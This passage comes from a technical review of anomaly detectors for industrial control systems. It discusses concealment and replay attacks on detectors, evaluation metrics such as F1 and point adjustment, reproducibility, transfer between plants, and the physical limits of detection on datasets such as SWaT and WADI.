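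Results can also change with the choice of test. Autoregression failed the temporal consistency test in the preprint but passed in the thesis, where the false readings broke temporal consistency more abruptly. PASAD missed statistical inconsistencies on SWaT but detected them on BATADAL. A detector that fails one test has a gap even if it passes others, because a pass shows only that it detected that particular set of readings.

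### A detector built to pass

Erba then combined two detectors so that each covers what the other misses. One is a state-space model with coefficients estimated from normal data, which predicts the seven tank levels from the other 24 continuous sensors and keeps a cumulative sum of the residuals. The other learns how much each sensor normally varies within a window of time and raises an alarm when the variation becomes too small. The combined system raises an alarm when either detector does.

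On the original BATADAL attacks, the state-space model and the variation check combined had a recall of 0.61 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, about the same as the fully connected autoencoder. Alone, the state-space model had a recall of 0.18 and the variation check 0.46. When attacks broke temporal or statistical consistency, the combined recall was 1.00, but the variation check detected none of the temporal attacks. When only some channels were falsified, the combination did about as well as the autoencoders, though its recall fell faster once the attacker controlled 30 or more channels.

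These recalls are higher than on the original attacks because the false readings themselves violate consistency. An attacker who uses them against this detector makes the disturbance easier to find. But Erba designed the detector after seeing which tests defeated the others, and evaluated it on those same tests and on one simulated plant. How it would handle other kinds of inconsistency is unknown.

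### What recorded attacks leave out

Erba attributes the failures partly to the data. None of the SWaT, WADI and BATADAL datasets contains the kinds of readings the thesis uses to test temporal and statistical consistency, and only BATADAL contains some of the kind it uses to test spatial consistency. Developers who train and tune a detector on these datasets won't see that it ignores a property if no attack in the data depends on that property.

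Erba and Tippenhauer recommend adding such tests to the public datasets and examining what a detector checks as well as how it scores. Erba published the code for extending a dataset with them. A detector with a recall of 0.63 on recorded attacks may have learned how water moves through the plant, or it may have learned a list of usual values. Tests that break one property at a time help a developer tell which, and F1 does not.

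### Replaying part of the readings

An attempt to conceal an attack can also expose it by breaking the spatial relations a detector has learned. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) studied replay, in which the attacker reports earlier normal readings during a disturbance. Security researchers commonly assume that replay conceals attacks very well, and replaying every channel on BATADAL did reduce an autoencoder's recall from 0.60 to zero.

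When attackers replayed old readings on only some of the channels, the detector on average flagged more attack time than when they hid nothing. Recall fell only when 40 of the 43 channels were old recordings. The old readings described the plant in one condition and the genuine readings described it in another, so the detector could pick up this contradiction as well as the original disturbance. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay backfires on an attacker who can reach less than 95% of the channels.

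Their own results do not support so general a rule. On BATADAL, replay lowered recall from 0.60 to 0.36 when the attacker could alter only one PLC's readings. On WADI, replaying a small part of the channels lowered recall in one experiment, but replaying one PLC's readings left it almost unchanged, at 0.64 compared with 0.68. Whether partial replay raises alarms depends on how strongly the genuine channels are related to the replayed ones, and on whether the detector has learned those relationships. Feng's rules, which also link channels, lost almost all their recall in a similar situation.

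### Does evasion cost the attacker the physical effect?

Kravchik and Shabtai reached a much more favourable conclusion about neural networks. They report that an attacker could evade their detector only by giving up the intended effect on the plant. They infer from this that networks trained on data that obey physical laws can be trusted more than networks trained on less constrained data, such as image classifiers, which small changes to a picture can mislead.

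Their study and that of Erba and colleagues both tested neural networks on water data, but little else matches.

| | Kravchik and Shabtai | Erba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors | Their own neural networks | Another team's autoencoder; LSTM and convolutional detectors rebuilt from papers |
| Data | 18 SWaT attacks that used false sensor readings | BATADAL and WADI, with a live trial at WADI |
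| Where the false readings go | To the PLC and the detector | Only to the supervisory system and its detector |
| Attacker's knowledge | The complete detector, including its weights | Either the complete detector or only recorded normal data |
| Result | Avoiding the alarm meant losing the physical effect | Recall fell from 0.60 to 0.14 on BATADAL, and from 0.68 to between 0.07 and 0.31 on WADI |

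The disagreement depends on where the false readings go. In Kravchik and Shabtai's setting, a single false value must both mislead the PLC into doing harm and stay close to what the detector expects. Suppose the PLC closes a tank's inlet valve when the reported level reaches 2.5 metres, and the flows imply that the level should rise by 0.2 metres an hour. If the false reading rises at that rate, the PLC closes the valve on time and the tank does not overflow. If it rises more slowly, the water rises too high, but the detector can notice that the reading no longer fits the flows. Urbina and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they experimented with false level readings at SWaT.

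The attacker in Erba and colleagues' study does not face this trade-off, because the PLC never receives the false readings. Making them look more normal therefore does not reduce the attack's physical effect.

Each side argues that its attacker is realistic. Kravchik and Shabtai argue that sensors are often spread over a large area, where an intruder can tamper with them or their cables, while the PLC is in a protected, monitored centre. They regard control of the plant's internal network as much less practical. Erba and colleagues point to earlier work in which researchers took over the link between a PLC and the supervisory system in practice, and Erba and Tippenhauer describe the attacker in Kravchik and Shabtai's study as a weakened version of theirs. The intrusions that US agencies reported in 2026 fit the stronger attacker better, because the intruders altered the PLCs' logic and also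 changed the data on operators' screens. Someone with that access can cause damage by altering the logic and hide it by changing the displayed data.

Kravchik and Shabtai's evidence is also less direct. They had no access to the testbed, so they altered recorded attacks and could not observe what the changed readings would have done to real tanks. They acknowledge this, and that attacks absent from the SWaT recording might be easier to conceal. Erba and colleagues ran their detector live at WADI. It detected four of five unconcealed attacks on the process and none when the readings were falsified, although in that trial the attacker could alter every reading the detector received.

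Both results can be right. If an attacker controls only the sensors and the detector receives exactly the values the PLC acts on, the detector provides the protection that Kravchik and Shabtai describe. A detector fed by the supervisory network does not, because an attacker there can alter the detector's copy of the readings without changing the PLC's.

That protection also fails against some attackers who know the detector. In *White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Erba and Tippenhauer later found that such an attacker can completely evade a wide range of detectors, including some that use no neural network, while altering fewer readings than the earlier tests needed.

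## Measuring detection performance

Tests that break one kind of consistency can reveal what a detector ignores. A plant owner also needs to know how many attacks it catches, how soon, and how often it raises false alarms. Published scores are a poor guide to these because the same alarms can produce an F1 score near zero or a perfect one, depending on how the evaluator counts detections.

### What each measure rewards

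Most evaluations compare a detector's alarms with the attack labels one reading at a time. True positives (TP) are attack readings that the detector flagged, false positives (FP) are normal readings that it flagged, and false negatives (FN) are attack readings that it missed. The point-level measures follow from these counts:

precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

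Event-level measures treat each attack as one item. Event-level recall is the share of attacks during which the detector raised at least one alarm. Detection delay is the time from the start of an attack to the first alarm.

Suppose a recording has one reading a second for 10,000 seconds and contains two attacks, one of 1,800 seconds and one of 200. Four imaginary detectors would score as follows:

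| What the detector flags | Precision | Point-level recall | F1 | Attacks found | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the long attack, nothing else | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 of 2 | 0 s |
| Ten seconds of each attack, starting 20 seconds in | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 of 2 | 20 s |
| The second half of each attack | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2 of 2 | 500 s |
| Every second of the recording | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 2 of 2 | 0 s |

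F1 ranks the detector that missed a whole attack highest and the one with two brief, prompt alarms lowest. An operator who investigates as soon as an alarm sounds would probably prefer the opposite order. Event-level recall means little without a count of false alarms, because a detector that is always in alarm finds every attack. Average delay covers only the attacks that a detector finds, so missing the difficult ones can improve it.

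Precision also depends on how common attacks are. A detector that flags 80% of attack time and 1% of normal time has a precision of 0.92 on SWaT's test data, about 12% of which is attack time. In a plant that is under attack for one hour a year, the same detector's precision would be below 0.01. Accuracy, the share of all readings classified correctly, is even less informative. According to *SoK*, a detector that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 0.88 on SWaT.

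### One long attack

Differences in attack length badly distort point-level scores on SWaT. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Boggia, Teixeira de Lima and Malaescu, 2025) counts 35 labelled attacks in the test data. The shortest lasts 101 seconds and the average is 26 minutes, but the longest lasts almost ten hours. According to *SoK*, that one attack contains 63% of all attack readings. With no false alarms, a detector that flagged every second of it and missed the other 34 attacks would have an F1 of 0.77, while one that flagged every second of the other 34 and missed this one would have an F1 of 0.54.

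*SoK* tested five published detectors on SWaT, along with a sixth that raised alarms at random half the time. The recurrent network by Kim and colleagues had by far the lowest point-level recall, mainly because it missed the ten-hour attack, although it found most of the others. Point-level recall gives longer attacks more weight, but there is no good reason to do so, since nothing suggests that an attack's length reflects its severity.

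Some measures take time into account. The eTa family gives every attack equal weight in recall and gives long alarms diminishing credit in precision. The affiliation measures use the distance in time between alarms and the nearest attack, and compare it with what random alarms would achieve.

These measures changed the ranking of the five detectors. The rules mined by Feng and colleagues did best on many measures, but a plot showed that they raised so many short false alarms that the team judged them the least usable. The rules scored poorly only on the eTa measures, where SIMPLE, a detector that makes four basic checks, did well. But the random detector had a higher affiliation F1 than both PASAD and TABOR, so a newer measure can mislead too. The team recommends reporting several measures and plotting the alarms.

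Fung and colleagues (2022) had reached a similar conclusion about reconstruction-based detectors such as autoencoders. *SoK* summarises their work as finding that time-aware measures suit these detectors better and that point-level scores may mislead. Misleading scores matter most when a developer uses them to choose a model. Choosing among autoencoders by point-level F1 on SWaT favours the one that best covers the ten-hour attack, almost regardless of how it handles the other 34 attacks.

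### Point adjustment

Point adjustment is a common way to avoid penalising brief alarms. If a detector flags any reading during a labelled attack, the evaluator counts every reading in that attack as flagged. In a 1,000-second attack with one flagged second, point-level recall is 0.001 without the adjustment and 1.0 with it. Precision also rises, because the adjustment adds true positives but no false positives. If the detector also flagged nine normal seconds, its precision would rise from 0.10 to 0.99. With the adjustment, two detectors in the table of imaginary detectors would have a perfect F1: the one with ten-second alarms and the one that flagged only the second half of each attack.

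Chance alone can then produce a high score. A detector that flags 1% of seconds at random has a probability of 1 − 0.99ⁿ of flagging at least one second of an attack that lasts n seconds. That probability is 64% for SWaT's shortest attack and almost 100% for its longest. With the attack lengths that Boggia and colleagues list, such a detector would have an F1 of about 0.02 on SWaT without point adjustment and about 0.95 with it.

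*DARTs* (2025), which proposes a detector for data with many channels, still uses point adjustment for all its results, including those on SWaT and WADI. Other recent papers avoid it. Bommireddy and colleagues describe it as commonly used but report unadjusted scores for PhaseNet++, and Shi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that it inflates scores and distorts comparisons. Event-level recall also counts an attack as detected after a single alarm, but it does not inflate precision, provided that the evaluator also reports the false alarms.

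### How 609 papers measured success

The *SoK* review covers 609 papers, published up to 2021, that propose intrusion detectors for industrial systems, some using network traffic and others process data. It counted 186 variants of metrics. Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 made up 59% of all uses, and point-level measures as a whole made up about 90%. Only 48 papers reported detection delay, and only 16 used the newer time-aware measures, although researchers had known since 2014 that point-level scores can mislead on this kind of data.

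Many papers reported too little for a reader to judge the detector. Of the 354 that used at least one of the four common measures, 82 gave all four. Another 157 papers gave no numerical measure and described their results in words or graphs. At least a fifth of the papers that reported recall gave no figure that false alarms would affect, so a detector that always raised an alarm could have matched their results.

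On average, a paper also compared its detector with only 0.5 others, although about six earlier detectors had been tested on the same dataset with the same metric. Five papers in six used a single dataset, and only seven combined public datasets from two sources. These figures only cover papers up to 2021, but in 2026 *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* still named differences in datasets, metrics and set-ups as an obstacle to comparing methods.

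### Attacks missing from the training data

A detector that learns from labelled attacks may recognise only those attacks. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A False Sense of Security?* with three published classifiers: a random forest, a support vector machine and a recurrent network. The data were 274,628 network packets from a small gas pipeline, about 22% of them from attacks of 35 types in seven categories. The usual evaluation draws training and test packets at random, so every type of attack appears in both. Kus and colleagues instead retrained the classifiers without one category of attack and measured how many packets of that category the classifiers still caught.

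Recall, here the share of attack packets flagged, fell to between 3.2% and 14.7% for some unseen types of attack. The detailed results include an even lower figure for the random forest, which caught 2.2% of the commands that maliciously changed the controller's parameters when it had not trained on them, compared with 97.8% when it had. Precision hardly changed, so anyone measuring only precision would have missed the problem.

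The random forest and the recurrent network still flagged almost all packets in one category omitted from training, because those packets, like those of another category in the training data, used function codes that never occur in normal traffic. In a second experiment, the team trained the classifiers on one category at a time, and they mostly recognised other categories only where the attacks changed similar fields. Kus and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had learned signatures of particular attacks.

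This result does not apply directly to detectors trained only on normal data, because they have no attack examples to memorise. The packets from the gas pipeline also differ from the slow, continuous readings of a water plant. Among the detectors described so far, the closest match is the original classifier by Chen and colleagues, which trained on altered control programs.

The study also does not show that training on normal data solves the problem. Such a detector catches a new attack only if the attack leaves a large enough residual, and in the consistency tests many physically impossible readings did not. Recorded attacks can also influence a detector that never trains on them. Ozbek and colleagues, for instance, set thresholds using labelled attacks, and Kravchik and Shabtai used test data to help choose channels. A score on the same attacks is then weaker evidence of how the detector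 would handle others. Measuring its performance on new attacks requires keeping some types of attack out of every such decision.

### Reproducing published results

An independent team can check a result only if it has the data and enough detail to rebuild the detector. The *SoK* review found obvious links to source code in 21 of the 609 papers. Kus and colleagues contacted the teams behind four recent papers to find more classifiers to test and received one reply, which was negative. They then tried to rebuild the detectors from the descriptions but could not match the published results.

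*IPAL* had more success, partly because it chose detectors with available code or data. It rebuilt eight and reproduced the results of seven. The original data for the eighth were not available, but the rebuilt detector gave the same output as the original program on other data. Three of the eight use process data: PASAD, TABOR and Kim's recurrent network. The rebuilt TABOR found the same nine attacks as the original in the first stage of SWaT, with slightly different timing.

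A rebuilt detector may not perform as the original did. Erba and Tippenhauer could not reproduce the published results for Feng's mined rules on SWaT or WADI, and Wolsing and colleagues could not reproduce them on WADI. The gap could come from details missing in the paper, different settings or different versions of the data, and the published results are not enough to tell which.

Two scores may not be comparable even if both can be reproduced, because studies measure detection differently. PASAD's designers judged its results from graphs, TABOR's designers defined their own measures, and Kim and colleagues counted an attack as found even if the alarm came 15 minutes after it had ended. When counting false alarms, Wolsing and colleagues ignored alarms only in the first 60 seconds after an attack. Some grace period is reasonable because a plant takes time to recover, but a long one can cause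 a false alarm to be counted as a detection.

### Moving a detector to another plant

Transfer can mean fitting the same method to a second plant's data, or running a model fitted to one plant on another without retraining. *IPAL* tested the first, easier kind. It surveyed 53 detectors and found no fundamental reason why most should work only with one industry or protocol. It then trained PASAD, TABOR and Kim's network on the first stages of SWaT and WADI and on the boiler in HAI.

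| Detector | Attacks found on SWaT | Attacks found on WADI | Result on HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASAD | 6 | 2 | 2 attacks, 22 false alarms |
| TABOR | 9 | 4 | Flagged most of the recording |
| Kim's recurrent network | 10 | 8 | 2 attacks, 5 false alarms |

All three did worse on HAI and found fewer attacks on WADI, though WADI also contains fewer. Limited computing power also constrained PASAD's training on WADI. The team attributes the worse results on HAI to noisier data with fewer clear cycles. They conclude that Kim's network does generalise, which is generous given that it found two attacks on HAI and did poorly on both HAI and BATADAL in the comparison with GeCo.

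*IPAL* also ran the three detectors on a water testbed recording that contains both physical and network attacks. TABOR found nine attacks, five of them physical, and PASAD found seven, three of them physical. Kim's network found none of the physical attacks, although it works on the kind of data in which they should appear. The choice of attacks in a dataset can therefore determine which detector looks better.

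*Ti-iLSTM* attempts the harder kind of transfer. Its classifier is trained on labelled SWaT data and then applied to WADI without retraining, although the two plants have different channels. The paper lists 162,824 attack samples from WADI, but the counts by Boggia and colleagues imply that WADI's test recording has only about 10,000 attack readings and about 163,000 normal ones. The paper may have swapped the labels. Until that is clarified, its WADI results are weak evidence that a trained model can transfer between plants.

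Wolsing (2026), in *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*, a doctoral dissertation, identifies five problems in the field:

- Research on each industry proceeds separately.
- Evaluations do not capture everything a detector can do.
- Researchers favour complex methods with little justification.
- Few try to transfer existing methods to other industries.
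- Few consider how an operator should select and deploy a detector.

Wolsing argues that lightweight detectors can be effective and work across industries, and that combining several detectors improves detection while reducing false alarms. The dissertation brings together earlier papers, including *SoK*, *IPAL* and the GeCo study, so it does not confirm them independently. The same group of researchers at RWTH Aachen University and the Fraunhofer FKIE institute also wrote the study of unseen attacks. They publish their evaluation tools, which makes their work easier for others to check.

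### Scores from 2025 and 2026

No two rows in this table of recent results use the same protocol:

| Detector | SWaT | WADI | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhaseNet++ (Bommireddy and colleagues, 2026) | F1 0.91 | – | Scores windows; threshold from normal data; normal windows from the undisturbed week |
| LSTM autoencoder (Ozbek and colleagues, 2026) | F1 0.881 | – | Threshold from labelled validation data |
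| GeCo (Wolsing and colleagues, 2025) | F1 0.862 | F1 0.477 | Scores readings; alarm settings chosen for each dataset |
| Graph network with plant knowledge (Lee and colleagues, 2026) | F1 0.823 | F1 0.649 | Threshold that gave the highest F1 |
| CANDI (2026) | F1 0.74 | – | Threshold that flags 1% of normal validation data; model updates during the test |
| Five detectors (Shi and colleagues, 2026) | AUC 0.428 to 0.887 | AUC 0.450 to 0.886 | Scores readings after a 13-hour warm-up; no threshold; original normal reference |

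The highest F1 comes from one of the easier tests. Bommireddy and colleagues scored 2,080 normal windows and 546 attack windows, and counted a window as an attack if any reading in it was part of one. Attacks therefore make up 21% of their test, compared with 12% of the original recording, which raises precision even if the detector is no better.

AUC measures only how well a detector ranks anomalous samples above normal ones, so a detector with a high AUC can still signal an alarm for most of the day, as FuSAGNet did on SWaT.

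Both F1 scores are clearly lower on WADI than on SWaT, and neither comes from a threshold set on normal data alone. An owner who has no recorded attacks will probably get lower scores than those in the table.

### What an evaluation has to state

A trustworthy evaluation specifies the dataset version, the channels and rows removed, and the boundary between training and test data. It also lists every decision that used recorded attacks, from the choice of channels to the threshold. Small errors in describing the data can make results ambiguous. The results table in *DARTs*, for example, lists 55 channels for SWaT and 51 for a Mars-rover dataset, while Boggia and colleagues give the reverse, so readers cannot be sure which column belongs to which dataset.

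Readers also need to know the scoring rules, including whether the evaluator counted readings, windows or attacks, used point adjustment, or allowed a grace period. Results for each attack, with the detection delay and the number of false alarms a day in normal operation, are more useful than one total. Neural networks need several training runs because their scores can vary between runs. TranAD's F1 on SWaT, for example, had a standard deviation of 0.23 across runs.

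A simple baseline shows whether a test is difficult. Boggia and colleagues include one that uses the size of the raw readings as the anomaly score, with no model. If it does well, the dataset gives no reason to prefer a complex detector. Similarly, if a random detector scores well, the metric is a poor measure of detection. *SoK* also recommends testing on plants from different sources, and asks dataset makers to fix the measures in advance, as HAI's makers did, so that developers cannot pick the most flattering ones.

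Publishing the code lets others repeat the whole experiment. If the code can't be published, the team recommends publishing the detector's alarms, because anyone with the labels can then calculate whichever measure they need.

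## What the detectors do not cover

A detector can miss an attack because its model is poor, in which case a better model of the same data would catch it. It can also miss an attack because the reported data contain little or no trace of it, and training cannot make up for the missing information.

Comparing several detectors on one recording helps to separate these causes. On WADI, Shi and colleagues found that GeCo's normal reference still fitted, so drift does not explain why GeCo ranked attacks much worse than NSIBF. The readings contained evidence of the attacks, but GeCo's equations picked up less of it. A detector can also lose evidence when it combines all its residuals into a single score, so a low AUC does not prove that an attack left no trace in the readings.

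### Deviations smaller than normal noise

If a threshold is high enough to let ordinary noise through, false readings with equally small residuals also get through. An attacker who knows the threshold can keep residuals below whatever value the plant sets, so recall stays at zero and cannot be used to compare detectors.

Urbina and colleagues therefore measure how much harm such an attacker could do. For each threshold, they run the detector on normal data and divide the length of the record by the number of false alarms to get the average time between false alarms. They then estimate how far the attacker can push a signal's true value from its reported value in a fixed period without causing an alarm. For each detector, they plot the largest undetected deviation per unit of time against the average time between false alarms. A lower curve is better because the attacker can do less harm at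 the same false alarm rate.

Suppose a PLC closes a tank's inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. An attacker then needs a hidden error of more than 0.3 metres to spill water. Two imaginary detectors might allow these errors within 40 minutes:

| Average time between false alarms | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
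| 8 hours | 0.25 m | 0.10 m |
| 24 hours | 0.45 m | 0.15 m |

If the operators accept only one false alarm a day, detector A lets the attacker flood the room and detector B does not.

The levels in this example come from a real tank at SWaT, where Urbina and colleagues tried 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. A test of single readings prevented an overflow only with thresholds so low that they caused many false alarms. A cumulative sum prevented it with one false alarm every 170 minutes on average. Urbina and colleagues consider that rate tolerable, but it means more than eight false alarms a day for one tank. They also estimated it from only eight hours of normal operation, in which a detector with that average would raise about three false alarms.

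The cumulative sum does better because the attacker can use up its margin only once, and afterwards it tolerates only the allowance. A single-reading test tolerates an error as large as its threshold at every step, so raising the threshold gives the attacker more room each time.

A better model of the process also reduces the error an attacker can cause undetected. In a simulated power grid, models that used the controller's commands as well as the readings cut the undetected frequency error about tenfold compared with autoregression on the readings alone. Only such a model combined with a cumulative sum kept the error below 0.5 hertz, above which the grid can run into trouble. This result assumes that the commands the detector receives are genuine.

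The measure has weaknesses. The team tried several attack strategies and plotted the damage from the worst one on the vertical axis, but a cleverer attacker might do more. The two axes also need different kinds of data. Records from a working plant give realistic false alarms, but nobody can attack such a plant to measure the damage. A testbed allows attacks that don't break the equipment, and a simulation allows any attack but gives less realistic false alarms.

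#### Choosing a threshold under this trade-off

Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks*, warn that designers who assume normally distributed noise may get far more false alarms than they expect. They use a generalised form of Chebyshev's inequality to set a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit for a family of noise distributions. To keep false alarms to 1% for one sensor, a designer needs a threshold of about 2.6 standard deviations if the noise is normal, but the ordinary inequality gives 10 if only the mean and variance are known. With the higher threshold, an attacker can do more harm without raising an alarm.

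*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) proposes changing the threshold at random from one period to the next. Some periods then have few false alarms, while stricter ones leave little room for hidden errors. Operators still have to handle the extra alarms in the strict periods, and the method helps only if the attacker cannot find out which threshold is in force.

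#### Low-amplitude attacks in WADI

*Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, a March 2026 paper, attributes poor results on WADI partly to three of the 15 attacks, which changed readings by less than one standard deviation of normal process noise. The paper considers this a fundamental limit on recall (probably the share of attack readings flagged) for any detector trained without attack labels.

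| Detector | Recall on SWaT | Recall on WADI |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 0.528 | 0.306 |
| USAD | 0.731 | 0.450 |
| GDN | 0.742 | 0.475 |
| TranAD | 0.772 | 0.501 |
| The paper's own method | 0.766 | 0.505 |

Every detector did much worse on WADI. The three small attacks can explain only part of that, because they are a fifth of the attacks and even the best detector missed about half of the attack readings. The other detectors' scores also depend on the set-up. For example, TranAD's F1 on WADI is 0.602 in this paper and 0.252 in the comparison by Lee and colleagues.

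The claim about "any" detector is also too strong, because one standard deviation is a limit only for single readings. Suppose a level sensor's readings have a standard deviation of 5 millimetres and an attack shifts them by 2.5. A single reading gives almost no evidence of the attack. The average of 100 independent readings has a standard deviation of only 0.5 millimetres, so the shift is five standard deviations. Real noise is rarely independent from one second to the next, so a detector needs more readings than this, but it can still detect a lasting shift. The paper's method similarly compares the average and joint variation of the last 60 residuals with those in normal operation. On one long SWaT attack, it raised the alarm after 43.5 seconds, compared with 88 for TranAD.

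Averaging does not remove a persistent error. If a flow meter reads 1% too high on an inflow of 5 cubic metres an hour, the expected level in a tank of 10 square metres is wrong by 5 millimetres after an hour and 12 centimetres after a day. A detector that tolerates this ordinary calibration error will also miss an attack of the same size and direction. A more accurate meter or an independent level sensor would narrow this gap, but more training on the same channels would not.

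### When every reading is false

If an attacker makes an overflowing tank report exactly the readings of a healthy tank that is filling normally, a detector receives the same numbers from both and must give the same result. Whatever its model or threshold, it cannot raise an alarm for the overflowing tank without also raising one for the healthy tank. This is why even the most robust detector in Erba and Tippenhauer's tests failed once all its inputs were false but consistent with each other.

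Control theorists have worked out similar limits for attackers who control only some channels. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) proves that, in a linear system, an attack is undetectable exactly when it moves the hidden state without affecting anything the detector measures. A designer can often check whether such attacks exist by knowing only which variables in the plant influence which, because the exact coefficients matter only in exceptional cases. The paper also proves that a detector that examines each moment separately cannot detect any attack on the process dynamics.

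**Independent sensors.** The direct remedy is a sensor reading that the attacker cannot reach. The partial replay experiments support this, because autoencoders kept some of their recall when only three of 43 channels were genuine. But extra equipment helps only if its data take a separate path. SWaT has a backup PLC for each stage, and Urbina and colleagues found that the backups neither prevented nor detected their attacks. The backups protect against PLC failure but not against readings falsified on the way to the PLC.

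Every additional sensor costs money to install, calibrate and secure. Dán and Sandberg studied which sensors a power grid operator should protect when the budget covers only a few.

Authentication lets a receiver check that a message came from a particular device and that nobody changed it on the way. Erba and Tippenhauer note that industrial protocols typically lack it because plants must stay compatible with old equipment and the devices have little computing power. Authentication would stop an attacker on the network from altering readings, but not help against a compromised sensor that signs its own false values.

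*A PUF-Based Security Framework for Fault and Intrusion Detection* (2026) proposes using a physically unclonable function, a hardware component whose tiny manufacturing differences give it responses that nobody can copy. The component reads the sensors' voltages from the PLC's input register, compares them with a baseline and writes the result to the PLC's memory, where an operator can see discrepancies. The design keeps costs down because it requires no change to the control system's architecture. However, both the input and the result pass through the PLC, so the check is weak against an intruder who controls the PLC.

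The plant can also use active monitoring, which adds small, unpredictable changes to its commands and checks that the sensors respond. Replayed sensor recordings would not show the response. This is most useful for a process that stays constant for long periods, because there is little other movement to check. Engineers may object because each change moves the process away from its best operating point. The method also fails against an attacker who knows the process dynamics and can read the commands, because they can calculate the expected response.

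The control rules that *SRLR* recovers can expose altered PLC logic or firmware, but the method assumes that the sensor readings are true. If the readings are false, a PLC that responds to them correctly passes the check even if it damages the plant.

*A multi-layered embedded intrusion detection framework for programmable logic controllers* (2025) puts the detector inside the PLC. There it can observe activity in the controller that a network monitor cannot, but it also uses computing time that the control program needs. The evaluation therefore covers network delay and the effect on real-time control, as well as detection in six attack scenarios.

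### Rare but legitimate states

Detectors also flag legitimate states that are rare or missing in the training record. For *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (2026), a study for the French electricity company EDF, Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues applied 29 detectors to 25 years of hourly data from the Blayais nuclear plant to look for clogged cooling-water filters. Many detectors raised false alarms on the same dates. Two of these dates, in July 2012 and July 2013, corresponded to scheduled shutdowns of one reactor.

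Averaging the scores of all 29 detectors gave one of the six best results, so combining detectors reduces their individual errors. But combining them cannot remove an error that most of them share, and almost any detector trained on few scheduled shutdowns will score one as abnormal.

A longer record narrows this gap if someone confirms that the added periods were normal. But the readings alone cannot show whether a shutdown was planned. Parrino and colleagues identified the shutdowns from external records, including those of the French nuclear safety authority. An operator can do the same with maintenance plans, but must then keep them accurate and protect them from tampering.

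Physical equations are another remedy, because a tank's mass balance still holds during a shutdown, but they take more work to write for larger plants. According to the 2025 review *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, the detector ATTAIN relies on a digital twin that needs a comprehensive set of system equations, which becomes unmanageable for WADI's 123 channels. An owner could instead write equations only for the few tanks or reactors where an error would be dangerous.

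### Quantities that no sensor measures

A detector cannot check a quantity that does not affect any of its input data. If a water plant has no sensor for a contaminant, and the contaminant does not affect flows, levels or other measurements, contaminated and clean water give the same data.

If an unmeasured quantity affects measured channels, a Kalman filter can sometimes estimate it, provided that the readings contain enough information. The estimate depends on the same readings and equations as the rest of the detector, so false readings can corrupt it too.

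The Blayais study relied on indirect evidence of this kind. Dead leaves carried by the rivers clog the filters, but none of the 13 channels measured leaves. They recorded the pressure difference across the filters and conditions that bring leaves to the plant, such as river flow and water level. Most detectors found the two obvious groups of clogging events but rarely the isolated ones. One shared false alarm, in March 2007, came when a high river flow was followed by a strong tide, a combination that favours clogging. Parrino and colleagues suggest that staff may have intervened before the filters blocked. Without a measurement of leaves or a record of any intervention, nobody can tell from the data whether the detectors were wrong.

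Plants often do not measure what an actuator actually does, either. At SWaT, for example, an acid pump kept running while it reported that it had stopped. *Time Constant* (2024) identifies actuators by how quickly the process responds to them, which it calculates from sensor measurements. Earlier methods of this kind relied on the SCADA system's control channel, which an intruder may control. The new method does not rely on that channel, but it does need accurate sensor measurements.

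### Limiting harm when detection fails

Some defences limit the damage whether or not a detector notices the attack. In Urbina and colleagues' grid simulation, a compromised generator could hold the frequency away from 60 hertz when the controller reacted only to the present error. A controller that also added up past errors brought the frequency back. It did not prevent a large temporary deviation, which can be enough to damage a generator, and it did not help against false sensor readings. Running several such controllers in parallel can also make a grid unstable.

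*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) characterises the linear systems that a controller can keep safe even when some of their sensors are compromised. An engineer needs a linear model of the plant to use this result.

Safety interlocks, which are simpler, block commands that would take the process outside set limits. Like McLaughlin's C2, they depend on correct sensor readings, and they work only if the intruder can't tamper with them. The intruders described in the 2026 US advisory disabled alarm and shutdown logic inside the PLCs, so an interlock that runs on the same PLC as the control program may fail with it. A separate safety system with its own sensor avoids this but requires duplicate equipment.

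Automatic responses to false alarms can themselves cause harm. For a chemical process, Cárdenas and colleagues made the controller stop using its sensor readings after an alarm and estimate the state of the process from its own commands. They then checked that a false alarm would never push the tank pressure above its safe limit of 3,000 kilopascals. Urbina and colleagues recommend judging any automatic response by the damage it would do if the alarm were false.

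When clogged filters at Blayais trigger an automatic reactor shutdown, the shutdown protects the reactor without a learned detector. It is still expensive, because EDF loses generation, has to wait before restarting and must send specialised teams to the site. An earlier warning would give the staff a chance to clear the filters and avoid the shutdown.

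## Running a detector in a working plant

An alarm is useful only if someone can find its cause in time to act. *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) divides alarm work into three stages: setting up detection, diagnosing and responding to alarms, and improving the alarm system after an incident. Most research on learned detectors concerns the first stage. In the second stage, operators have to find out which sensor or actuator is at fault, whether the cause is an attack, a failure or planned work, and who is allowed to intervene.

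### Which sensor or actuator is at fault

The obvious way to locate the attacked channel is to rank the channels by residual size and inspect the top one first. Kravchik and Shabtai reported that this worked in eight of ten SWaT attacks. Fung, Zeng and Bauer, in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (2024), tested it on 67 manipulations of individual sensors and actuators from the SWaT and WADI recordings, and on another 89 that they simulated on the Tennessee Eastman process. When a detector first flagged an attack, they checked how the manipulated channel ranked.

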